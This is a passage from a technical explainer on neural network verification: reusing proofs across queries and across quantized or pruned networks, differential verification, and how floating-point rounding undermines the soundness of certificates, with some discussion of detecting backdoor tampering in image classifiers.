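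Adding templates can cancel the time saved. Making a separate template for each quarter of an MNIST image barely raised the match rate and increased the time per image to 3.49 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds without templates. For the 40-degree rotations, two templates were no faster than one, but three were faster.

On CIFAR-10, the formula underestimated the speed-up. With a template at layer 3 and a match rate of 33.7%, it gives a maximum of 1.24, but the measured speed-up was 1.41. If later layers take longer than early ones, as they may when many ReLUs are undecided, each match saves more time than the formula predicts. An inspector should therefore measure how long each layer takes.

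### Jointly stable neurons

The match rate ρ is the hardest part of the formula to predict. In their August 2026 study of six training methods, Das and colleagues linked it to how many neurons stay stable across the queries. One method was ordinary training, and another, PGD, trains the network on the most damaging altered images an attack can find. The other four, SABR, TAPS, CURE and CPD, are designed to make robustness easier to prove.

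Their measure, jointly stable neurons, is the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a fraction p of the queries. A template has to include more unstable neurons when this share is lower.

At p = 1, this measure gives an exact limit. If only 30% of a layer's 200 neurons are stable in every query, any template that covers all the queries has at least 140 unstable neurons. When p is below 1, the measure is only a guide. Suppose a layer has ten neurons and each is unstable in a different tenth of the queries. Each neuron is stable in 90% of the queries, so the measure at p = 0.9 is 100%, but a template that covers 90% of the queries must still include nine unstable neurons.

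Ten templates, each with one unstable neuron, might cover every query in this example. Each template would take as much computation as 20 ordinary proofs, so all ten would take as much as 200, more than a quarter of the work for 729 patch positions. The verifier would also have to compare each query with up to ten boxes. Working around scattered instability therefore takes a lot of computation even when small templates are easy to prove.

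When there are many queries, a template can save time without matching all of them. On the MNIST network trained with CURE, the share of jointly stable neurons fell as the threshold approached 100%, but one template still matched about 60 to 80% of the queries from layer 2 onwards, which is more than enough.

### A test with 750,000 queries per network

Das and colleagues then measured running times on a much larger workload, in which an attacker may change any three pixels. A 28-by-28 image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check one at a time, so verifiers check larger sets. If no change to a set of 100 pixels can alter the network's answer, no change to any three of those pixels can either.

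Every possible set of three pixels must fit inside at least one of the larger sets. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. In a smaller example, an image has six pixels and an attacker can change two. There are 15 possible pairs, but each is contained in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} or {3, 4, 5, 6}, so three proofs can replace 15. If the verifier can't complete the proof for one of the large sets, it breaks that set into smaller ones.

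Two tools, Calzone and CoVerD, generated the queries. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, which predicts the sizes of the sets in several possible designs and chooses one without building them all. Das and colleagues took up to 75,000 queries for each of ten images, or up to 750,000 per network. Ten images are a small sample of what a network might see, despite the large number of queries.

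They compared verification without templates, a fixed policy from earlier work that always puts one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3, and their own program, FastCert. They ran 48 comparisons across both image collections, both query tools and both verifiers (DeepZ and boxes). The table shows DeepZ's speed-ups over verification without templates on queries from Calzone. Values below 1 are slowdowns.

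| Network | Matches, fixed policy | Matches, FastCert | Speed-up, fixed policy | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large CPD network | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, convolutional CPD network | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, large CPD network | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
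| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Across all 48 comparisons, the fixed policy ranged from 1.91 times faster to 14% slower. It was slower whenever almost nothing matched, because the verifier still had to make the templates and compare every query with them.

The match rates in these results must be shares of the provable queries, since several exceed the share of all queries that the verifier could prove. On the MNIST network trained with CURE, FastCert's match rate was 85.3%, but the verifier could prove only 44.5% of the queries. So about 38% of all queries matched, which helps explain why the speed-up was only 1.24. Das and colleagues left SABR and TAPS out of this test because the verifier could prove too few queries on networks trained with them, even though TAPS had one of the higher match rates in their study of training methods.

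### How FastCert chooses templates

FastCert turns the cost formula into a test. Reuse saves time only if the match rate at layer k exceeds

(g/r + c) × L/(L − k).

In the MNIST example above, making a template takes as long as 20 proofs, and a comparison takes 2.5% as long as one proof. With these overheads, the break-even rate for 729 queries is about 7% at layer 2 and 37% at layer 6. For 64 queries, the layer 2 rate rises to 47%.

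Before verifying an image, FastCert takes these steps:

1. It calculates the break-even rate for each layer with one, two or four templates, and drops any layer where the rate would have to exceed 100%.
2. It makes the templates for each remaining option.
3. It pushes 200 sample queries up to the layer and counts how many match.
4. If the match rate is above the break-even rate, it keeps the option. When several numbers of templates pass at the same layer, it keeps the best one.
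5. It uses the chosen templates for the full set of queries, or none at all if no option passed.

For one MNIST image, FastCert chose two templates each at layers 2 and 3, and one each at layers 4 and 5. Das and colleagues used 200 sample queries because the estimated match rates varied a lot with fewer than about 150 and had steadied by 200. The estimate still has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, but the match rate was rarely close enough to the break-even rate for this error to change the decision.

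FastCert was faster than the fixed policy in 46 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and was slightly slower in one. Its average speedup, based on the individual results in the paper, was 1.13 times, which saved seven hours in total. The summary on Das and colleagues' laboratory page gives the speedup as 1.3 times.

Compared with using no templates, those results average a speedup of 1.24 times for FastCert and 1.09 times for the fixed policy. Most of the gain comes from networks trained to resist patches. On ordinarily trained networks, FastCert was 1.34 times faster for MNIST with DeepZ and between 0 and 4% slower in every other case. Its main benefit on such networks is that it limits the slowdown where templates are useless, which averaged 1.6%, compared with 10.1% for the fixed policy.

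Other improvements can save more time than templates do. On one MNIST network, DeepPoly took about eight times as long as DeepZ to process the same queries, so the choice of verifier mattered far more than reuse. Tighter bounds can also help. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows how to calculate exactly how much a linear expression can change when a few pixels change. If five pixels can raise a neuron's value by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an attacker can change two of them, the largest increase is 5 + 4 = 9. A box around the input region would allow all five changes at once, for an increase of 15. With the exact bound, the verifier CoVerD ran between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

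### Reusing conflicts in a complete verifier

Templates are designed for verifiers that push a shape through the network once. A complete verifier mainly works by ruling out combinations of on and off ReLUs. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the ruled-out combinations for later queries. They added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier descended from Reluplex.

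A conflict is a combination of ReLU states under which no input in the region produces the bad output. In the small network from the first section, suppose both pixels range over [0.2, 0.8] and the bad output is B scoring at least as high as A. When h2 is off, A − B = x1 + x2 − 0.2, which is at least 0.2, so "h2 off" is a conflict. The verifier then checks the case where h2 is on and finds a counterexample at (0.8, 0.2), where B scores 1.4 and A scores 1.0.

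The inspector now tries the smaller region [0.35, 0.65]. The verifier can skip the case where h2 is off, because a bad input there would also have been in the larger region. In the remaining case, A wins by at least 0.2, so the proof takes one case instead of two.

Reuse is sound when the new query has the same network, an input region inside the old one, and a set of bad outputs inside the old set. It isn't sound in general if the new region or set is larger than the old one. For example, if the pixels can range over [0, 1], the input (0, 0.1) turns h2 off and B scores higher, 0.2 to 0.1, so the conflict no longer holds.

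When there are many stored conflicts, Marabou uses a SAT solver, a program that solves logic problems with true-or-false variables. At each step of the search, the solver compares the ReLU states chosen so far with the conflicts. It may find that the current branch is impossible, or that another ReLU has only one possible state. For example, if "neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off" is a conflict and the verifier has switched neuron 1 on, neuron 2 must be on too.

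Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- **Finding the largest safe change.** A binary search looks for the largest ε at which an MNIST image keeps its label, and each query reuses conflicts from queries with a larger ε. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35. Marabou finished 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, up from 160.
- **Splitting difficult regions.** When a query times out, the verifier cuts its region in half and tries each half separately. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92.
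- **Explaining a prediction.** The verifier looks for a small set of input values that is enough to fix the answer. Of 1,000 traffic-sign images, only 70 produced reusable conflicts. For those 70, the average explanation shrank only from 849 values to 844.

The docking figure leaves out 189 queries that Marabou solved without splitting, so it had nothing to reuse. Marabou stores each conflict with all the ReLU choices that led to it, including unneeded ones. Shorter conflicts would rule out more branches, but finding them takes extra analysis.

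In some tasks, the region to verify grows from one query to the next instead of shrinking, so conflicts from earlier queries don't carry over. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reuses the way an earlier query divided the problem into cases. The verifier starts from that division but has to check the cases again for the new region.

In a search for triggers, neighbouring patch positions overlap but neither contains the other, so conflicts found for one can't be reused directly for the other. An inspector could first try to verify a 4-by-4 patch, which contains four positions of a 3-by-3 patch. If the proof succeeds, all four positions are verified. If it fails, its conflicts remain valid for each of them. Conflicts from a query about any wrong answer also remain valid for a query about one target class. Elsaleh and colleagues didn't test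 either use.

### Deciding whether to reuse proofs

An inspector can decide with a short trial before the main run:

1. Choose the verifier and the tightest affordable bounds first, because these choices can change the running time more than reuse does, and the match rates depend on them.
2. If the verifier is complete and later regions lie inside earlier ones, store the conflicts. Start with the larger regions where possible.
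3. If the verifier uses abstract states, count the queries about each image. With fewer than about 40, a template is unlikely to repay its cost.
4. On a few images, measure how long each layer takes, how long it takes to make a template, and how long a comparison takes.
5. Push about 200 sample queries to each candidate layer and count the matches as a share of all queries, including those the verifier can't prove.
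6. For each layer, multiply the match rate by the share of the running time that remains after it, then subtract the overheads. Use the layer with the largest positive result. If no result is positive, run the verifier without templates.

FastCert repeats its trial for every image, which adds little work when an image has 75,000 queries. Pham and Sun's search has only 676 positions per image, so a 200-sample trial would be almost a third of the work. But a network needs at least 95 rounds of five images, or 475 images, to pass their test for one target class. The inspector could spread the 200 samples over ten of these images and apply the resulting decision to the rest.

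## Carrying a proof over to a changed network

Suppliers often change networks for ordinary reasons, by quantizing the parameters, pruning (removing) weights that contribute little, or fine-tuning the network on new data. Each change invalidates the old certificates, because a certificate applies only to the exact parameters the verifier checked. Proof transfer is meant to certify the new version without repeating all the work. Sprecher and colleagues first used the term for reusing proofs between inputs, but it now usually means reusing them between networks.

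### Which weights a proof depends on

A proof that uses a template has two parts. The template's certificate depends only on the layers after the template, while the match between a query and the template depends only on the layers before it.

In the small network, the template at the hidden layer has h1 in [0.8, 1.2] and h2 in [0, 0.2]. It was enough to verify two input regions: a square, where both pixels range over [0.4, 0.6], and a strip, where x1 is 0.4 and x2 ranges over [0.4, 0.8].

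Suppose an update changes score B from 2·h2 + 0.2 to 6·h2 + 0.2. Both regions still match the template, but the template is no longer valid, because score B can now reach 1.4 inside it while score A can be as low as 0.8. The square contains a real violation at (0.6, 0.4), where A is 1 and B is 1.4. In the strip, h2 is always zero and B stays at 0.2, so A is still higher everywhere, but the verifier needs a new proof to show this.

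Now suppose the update leaves both score formulas alone and adds 0.1 inside h2, which becomes ReLU(x1 − x2 + 0.1). The template remains valid. For the strip, the bounds on h2 are now [0, 0.1], which still fit the template, so a single comparison completes the proof. For the square, the bounds are [0, 0.3], which don't fit. If the verifier continues from there with boxes, it finds that A is at least 0.8 and B at most 0.8. It can't exclude a tie, so it returns "unknown", although A wins by at least 0.2 throughout the square. DeepPoly would prove this margin, so the failure comes from the imprecision of boxes, not the update.

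Most real updates change weights in many layers at once, so a verifier has to recheck both the templates and the matches.

### Moving templates to the new network

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, present a tool called FANC that adapts templates to quantized or pruned networks. It takes five steps:

1. It makes templates from the original network, usually several per image, so that some may remain valid if others fail.
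2. It runs the image through the first layers of the new network, up to the template layer. This gives a single point and takes very little time.
3. It draws a box of a chosen size around that point and enlarges each template to include the box.
4. It checks whether each enlarged template still leads to the desired class in the new network, and discards those that don't.
5. It verifies the queries on the new network, stopping early whenever one matches a remaining template.

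Step 4 keeps the method sound, however poor the guess in step 3.

For example, suppose the update adds 0.05 inside h2 instead of 0.1. The square then gives h2 in [0, 0.25], which doesn't fit the old template. In the new network, the image (0.5, 0.5) produces h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.05. A box extending 0.2 in each direction from this point raises the template's upper limit for h2 to 0.25. Score B is then at most 0.7, still below 0.8, so the enlarged template is valid and covers the square. If the update adds 0.1, the same procedure raises the limit to 0.3 and the enlarged template fails.

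The table shows results for networks quantized to 8 bits, with queries that let a 2-by-2 patch take any values. The last column gives the speed-up for verifying both the original and the quantized network, counting the time to make the templates.

| Network | Neurons | Enlarged templates still valid | Seconds per image, no templates | With templates | Speed-up for both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
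| MNIST, fully connected | 1,400 | 78% | 30.3 | 11.5 | 1.91 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,456 | 85% | 34.3 | 25.6 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1,400 | 28% | 78.3 | 69.2 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 8,960 | 47% | 149.8 | 117.1 | 1.15 |

The paper's headline speed-up of up to 4.1 times excludes the time spent making the templates. With that time included, the speed-ups for an original network and one quantized version range from 0.99 to 2.35 times across all tested types of input change. Making templates is more worthwhile when they are reused for many versions. For the fully connected MNIST network and nine increasingly pruned versions, FANC was 1.73 times faster overall. It was about 2.8 times faster on each version with up to 60% of the weights removed, but gave no benefit once 80% were removed.

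Ugare and colleagues also suggest a quick way to predict whether transfer will work. They run the same sample images through both networks and record the largest relative difference at any layer. In the pruning test, the speed-up almost disappeared when this difference rose from 0.10 to 0.16.

All four networks were trained for robustness. The researchers left out ordinarily trained networks because the verifier usually couldn't prove robustness even for the original version, which left few proofs to transfer. FANC is also poorly suited to queries in which every pixel can change slightly, because there are too few of them per image to justify the computation needed to create the templates.

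### Reusing the division into cases

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that saves the tree of cases a complete verifier builds through branch and bound and reuses it for the next version of the network. IVAN starts with the final cases from the old proof, checks each one on the new network, and further splits any it can't prove.

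IVAN reuses the tree of cases from the old proof but none of its conclusions. The cases cover every possible combination of ReLU states in any network with the same structure, so proving all of them for the new weights gives a complete proof. Even a tree designed by an attacker could only slow the verifier down.

IVAN also records how much each split improved the bounds in the old run, removes those that barely helped, and gives priority to the useful ones if more splits are needed. In a worked example with four ReLUs, a verifier starting from scratch had to analyse nine cases, including intermediate ones. Starting from the old final cases reduced this to five, and removing an unhelpful split reduced it to three.

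IVAN sped up verification by a factor of 2.4 overall on quantized MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons, and by a factor of 3.8 on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The speed-up was largest on hard queries. In the best case, IVAN cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 by reducing a tree of 345 nodes to one with 14 final cases. Easy queries became slightly slower, but they took up little of the total time.

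The benefit depends on how much the network changes. On five classifiers, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times faster than starting from scratch with random changes of 2% to every weight. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five, because the old splits no longer suited the new network.

### How large a change a proof can absorb

Ugare and colleagues also prove that a small enough change to the last layer's weights can't invalidate a proof. Let y be the values entering the last layer, E the matrix of weight changes, and c a vector that selects the margin, such as (1, −1) for A − B. The update changes the margin by cᵀEy, whose size is at most ‖c‖ × ‖E‖ × ‖y‖. Here ‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ‖c‖ and ‖y‖ are ordinary vector lengths.

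If the old proof guarantees a margin of m and y is never longer than η, the same division into cases still works for every change with

‖E‖ < m / (‖c‖ × η).

For the square in the small network, splitting h2 into its two cases gives m = 0.4. The longest vector of hidden values is (1.2, 0), so η is 1.2 and the limit is 0.4/(1.41 × 1.2), about 0.24. An inspector who knows that the last layer changed by less than this can keep the certificate without rerunning the verifier. The specialised zero-knowledge proofs discussed earlier could show that the change is below this limit without revealing the weights, although the measured reliability of the norm proof remains in doubt.

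The limit is conservative because it covers every combination of changes to the four last-layer weights. If only the weight 2 in score B changes, it can rise to almost 4 and A will still win at every point in the square.

A single bit flip can easily exceed such limits. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping one bit can turn a stored 2 into 4, which produces a tie at (0.6, 0.4). Flipping one bit of 0.5 can turn it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A theorem about small weight changes therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can flip bits in memory, even if only one weight changes. The theorem also assumes that all earlier layers stay the same, so it doesn't cover quantization or fine-tuning of the whole network.

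### Rechecking old contradictions

Some complete verifiers close a branch of their search when they reach a contradiction, like the conflicts in the previous section. After an update to the network, it may be faster to check whether the old contradictions still hold than to search again.

In the square, for example, B can win only if B − A is at least zero. When h2 is off, B − A equals 0.2 − x1 − x2, which is at most −0.6, so the verifier can close the branch. If an update raises the constant in score B from 0.2 to 0.5, the maximum becomes −0.3 and the branch stays closed. If the constant rises to 0.9, the maximum becomes 0.1, so the verifier has to search the branch again and finds a violation at (0.4, 0.4), where B is 0.9 and A is 0.8.

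Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, built this check into DeepInc, a version of the verifier Marabou. For each closed branch, DeepInc recomputes the bounds for the new network and tests whether they still lead to a contradiction. If they don't, it resumes the search from that branch. If the old search ended with a counterexample, DeepInc looks for a new one in the same branch first, then in nearby branches that the old search never reached.

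The researchers tested five ACAS Xu networks on seven properties each, with random changes of up to 5% in the weights. Between 86% and 89% of the old contradictions still held when all the weights changed. DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases and took half the total time. Most of the benefit came from properties that were false, where the measured acceleration was 4,101%, compared with 61% for properties that were true. (The paper's abstract reverses this and credits the largest gains to true properties.)

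*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) first reduces each contradiction to the part that is enough to cause it. For example, if a branch has h1 on and h2 off, but h2 being off is enough to cause the contradiction, only "h2 off" is stored. Li and Li call this a minimal unsatisfiable core, because removing anything more would remove the contradiction. Each core must be checked again against the new weights, unlike the conflicts that Elsaleh and colleagues reuse on a single network.

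Cores remained valid much more often after quantization than after pruning. On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, at least 90% of the cores remained valid after quantization in every case. On eight small MNIST networks, after pruning removed 20% of the connections, at least 80% of the cores remained valid in only about half the cases, and fewer than 20% did in a sixth of them. The average speed-ups were 14.1 for quantization and 9.2 for pruning, although three of the pruned cases became much slower.

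These speed-ups overstate the practical benefit, because Li and Li compared MUC-G4 with a basic solver they had written themselves. DeepInc was compared with a stronger solver, Marabou, but several verifiers can now solve every ACAS Xu query in the annual competition, so halving Marabou's time on these networks matters less than it did in 2023.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

The methods above prove again that the new network has a particular property. Differential verification instead bounds how far the new network's outputs can differ from the old one's. The inspector needs both networks but doesn't have to specify the right answer for each input.

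Bounding each network's scores separately and subtracting the results is simple but gives loose bounds on the difference. In the square example, with the update adding 0.1 inside h2, boxes put score B between 0.2 and 0.6 in the old network and between 0.2 and 0.8 in the new one. Subtracting these ranges suggests that the update could lower B by up to 0.4 or raise it by up to 0.6. Even two identical copies of the old network would appear to differ by up to 0.4.

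*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a better method, which pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and tracks the difference between them layer by layer. Let y′ and y be the new and old values entering a layer, and d = y′ − y. If the layer's weights and biases change from W and b to W′ and b′, the difference after the weighted sum is

W′d + (W′ − W)y + (b′ − b).

The first term carries forward the differences from earlier layers, and the others add the effect of this layer's changes. At a ReLU, the difference stays the same if both neurons are on and becomes zero if both are off. In other cases it may shrink, but it can't grow or change sign.

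In the example, the only difference before the ReLU is the added 0.1, so h2 rises by 0 to 0.1 and score B by 0 to 0.2. Score A doesn't change. The zonotope proof from the first section showed that A beat B by at least 0.4 everywhere in the square, so A still beats B by at least 0.2. This settles the case that was inconclusive when the verifier used boxes on the new network alone.

If the bounds are still too loose, *ReluDiff* divides the input region into smaller parts. It uses the gap between the two networks' gradients to choose the input whose range, when split, is most likely to tighten the bound on the difference. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the bounds by representing the difference after a ReLU with linear expressions instead of the plain intervals used in *ReluDiff*.

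VeryDiff, a tool described in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024), computes one zonotope for each of two networks and a third for the difference between them. If the networks are identical, the third zonotope stays at exactly zero through every layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates this with a worked example.

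The usefulness of these bounds depends on what "equivalent" means. Teuber and colleagues consider three definitions:

- The scores differ by less than a chosen ε for every input in the region.
- The two networks choose the same class for every input in the region.
- The two networks choose the same class wherever the original is sufficiently confident.

VeryDiff proved the first property much faster than earlier tools. Its median speed-up was above 10 in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 in the other. Tracking differences didn't help with the second property, because a small difference in scores can still change the answer when two classes are nearly tied. If the old scores are 1.00 and 0.99, a change of 0.01 in each can reverse their order. Any region that crosses a boundary between classes contains such near ties, so even a harmless update will usually fail.

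The third definition avoids this problem by ignoring inputs that the original network classifies with low confidence. VeryDiff proved 327% more queries of this kind than α,β-CROWN. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, its median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold. The comparison dates from 2024, but it shows how much worse a general verifier performs because it analyses the two networks separately.

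Even with these gains, proving either of the first two properties is coNP-complete, so it is as hard in the worst case as verifying a single network. The method works best on networks with similar weights and the same number of layers.

Recent work extends the same idea to one network with two similar inputs, to check that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each problem by whether the difference between a neuron's values for the two inputs is positive or negative, instead of whether the neuron itself is on or off. On 817 problems, its tool SABRE solved more cases and ran faster than methods that split on individual neurons. The same kind of split might help when comparing two networks, but the paper didn't test this.

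*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) deals with much larger models and checks only whether versions of a model written in different software frameworks perform equivalent calculations. This helps when an engineer moves a model to new software, but it doesn't show that two different sets of weights behave alike.

### What the result means for tampering

If the inspector's verifier proves a property of the trusted copy but fails to prove it for the delivered network, the two networks are different. Comparing hashes would show this with far less computation, but neither check shows why the networks differ. Legitimate quantization to 8 bits invalidated 72% of FANC's enlarged templates on one CIFAR-10 network.

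A counterexample is more useful, because the inspector can run it on both versions and see how the behaviour changed. It still doesn't prove malice, because quantization and fine-tuning can also introduce errors.

A proof that still holds after the network changes gives assurance only about the regions it covers. In the first section, an intruder raised a weight in score B from 2 to 20. The edit doesn't affect the strip, because h2 is zero there, and a new proof would show that A still wins by at least 0.6. But at (0.6, 0.4), the same edit makes the network output B. An attacker who knows which regions the inspector will check can place the trigger outside them.

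Even if every result is unchanged, the weights may not be the same. In the tests of DeepInc, random changes of up to 5% didn't alter the result for any property. FANC's measure of similarity has a related weakness. It compares the networks on ordinary images, but an attacker designs a backdoor so that the network still handles those images normally. A network with a new backdoor could therefore look very similar to the original and be a good candidate for proof transfer.

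Proof transfer is more useful against tampering when the input regions in the original proof cover possible triggers, such as a 2-by-2 patch at every position on an image. An inspector who has checked a network for small triggers could use FANC to repeat some of those checks after the network is quantized. But nobody has combined FANC with Pham and Sun's search, and FANC's results come only from robustly trained networks. A proof covering 2-by-2 patches also wouldn't cover a 4-by-4 trigger.

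Bounding the difference can cover much more, because the inspector doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like. In the small network, adding 0.1 inside h2 raises score B by at most 0.2 on every possible input. So any image that the old network assigned to A by a margin of more than 0.2 keeps its answer, with or without a trigger. The intruder's edit from 2 to 20 fails this test, because it raises B by 18·h2, which can be as much as 18. On larger networks, bounds over all possible inputs may be too loose to prove anything, so the inspector may have to use smaller regions, such as a set of images with a large patch that can take any values.

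Equivalence wherever the original network is confident is especially relevant to backdoors. A network without a backdoor should still confidently classify a stop sign as a stop sign when it has a small sticker on it. An updated network that had learned to classify stop signs with that sticker as speed limit signs would violate the property, provided that the region being checked included such signs.

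The guarantee has to cover every input in the region, though. *SimCert* (2026) offers probabilistic certificates that a compressed network behaves like the original. These may be enough to judge ordinary performance, but they can miss a backdoor for the same reason that random queries do.

Even an exact proof of equivalence can't expose a backdoor that the trusted copy already contains.

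## Making sure the proof applies to the network that runs

Most verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but the network that users query rounds its results, and a compiler has often rewritten it for particular hardware. The verifier may also contain a bug, or the inspector may have given it the wrong file. Any of these problems can leave the inspector with a certificate that doesn't apply to the network in use.

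### How rounding changes an answer

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of operations can change the result. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits and rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. In that format, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. The choice of format can also change the result. For example, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

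A single neuron may add up thousands of products. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once. On parallel processors the order can vary between runs, so a network may give slightly different scores for the same input.

Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises when computed exactly, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

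### Soundness on paper and in deployment

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network when computed with exact numbers. It is practically sound if everything it proves is true of every output the deployed network can produce, given its precision and rounding and any order in which it might add numbers.

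Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. For (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, such a verifier first puts 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, then subtracts 2⁵³ to get the interval [0, 2]. This contains both the exact answer, 1, and the 0 that a deployed program may produce. But if the verifier calculates (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 instead, it never needs to round and gets [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0.

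Szász and colleagues prove that this is a general problem:

- Interval calculations always contain the exact result, whatever order the verifier uses.
- They also contain the deployed result if the deployment always uses one order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding.
- If the deployment can use any order, some verifier orders miss possible results for some inputs.

A verifier could get a safe lower bound by using the order that gives the lowest result. But sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce that order, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

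The same results hold for zonotopes, DeepPoly and the CROWN family, because they all essentially reduce to interval calculations when they add fixed numbers. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help either, because the deployed network still rounds.

DeepZ, DeepPoly, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are designed to be theoretically sound. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly are also presented as theoretically sound, but they rely on optimisation programs and failed an earlier test for numerical errors inside the verifier. None of these tools is sound in practice for every deployment. Researchers have built networks that exploit the gap between theoretical and practical soundness to hide harmful behaviour, and Szász and colleagues found that every verifier they tested missed some of these networks.

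The problem was known by 2020, when *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* presented inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers.

### Bounding the rounding error

For honestly trained networks, the errors are usually tiny. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from a verifier that calculates exactly. A certificate is false if changing the input by a distance of ε or less alters the network's answer. For three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally use, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search found none for test images.

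An inspector who suspects tampering can't assume that the errors are this small, so Murray's method calculates a limit for them. It starts with a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead over another class can shrink as the input changes. With exact numbers, the answer is safe if the lead is greater than L × ε. Murray subtracts two further amounts, and requires

m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

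where m is the lead that the deployed network produces on the original input, E₁ is the largest possible rounding error in that lead, and E₂ is the largest possible rounding error anywhere within distance ε. The exact lead on the original input is at least m − E₁. Moving the input reduces it by at most L·ε, and rounding on the changed input reduces it by at most E₂.

Suppose m is 0.50 and L·ε is 0.45. The exact check passes with 0.05 to spare. If both rounding limits are 0.01, the lead is still at least 0.03 and the certificate remains valid. If both are 0.03, the lower bound on the lead is −0.01 and the method doesn't issue a certificate.

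The method finds the limits by going through the network layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by at most a known factor, and it adds some rounding error. If every layer can double the error and add one millionth, the limits after the first three layers are 1, 3 and 7 millionths. The method also checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

The limit on each layer's rounding error holds for any order of addition, because it depends only on how many products the layer adds and how large they are. In the 64-bit example with 2⁵³, the three terms have a combined size of about 2⁵⁴, and each rounding changes a number by at most a fraction 2⁻⁵³ of its size. The error is at most about 3 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 6. This puts the computed result between −5 and 7, a wide range that includes both 0 and 1.

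The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray could certify in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the results to tighten the limits.

| Data | Exact numbers | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
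| HIGGS, particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Allowing for rounding rules out few certificates on most of these tasks, but more than half on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have many more input values, so the calculation uses larger numbers relative to the change it must cover. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many deployed networks use to save memory, the method certified nothing.

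The image classifiers in these tests had eight to twelve hidden layers of 128 to 512 neurons. The proof assistant Rocq checked the mathematics, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases and the wrong one in 3%. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an option because its rounding errors are easier to limit, but the network would then have to run in that format.

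### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers also produce wrong results, as the penalties in the 2026 competition showed. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network, but users need other evidence to confirm a report that none exists.

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou to write out a proof that no bad input exists. The proof is a tree of cases, where each split depends on whether one ReLU is on or off. The end of each branch must show that no bad input fits that case. Linear inequalities are enough to show this, so Marabou can use the Farkas lemma.

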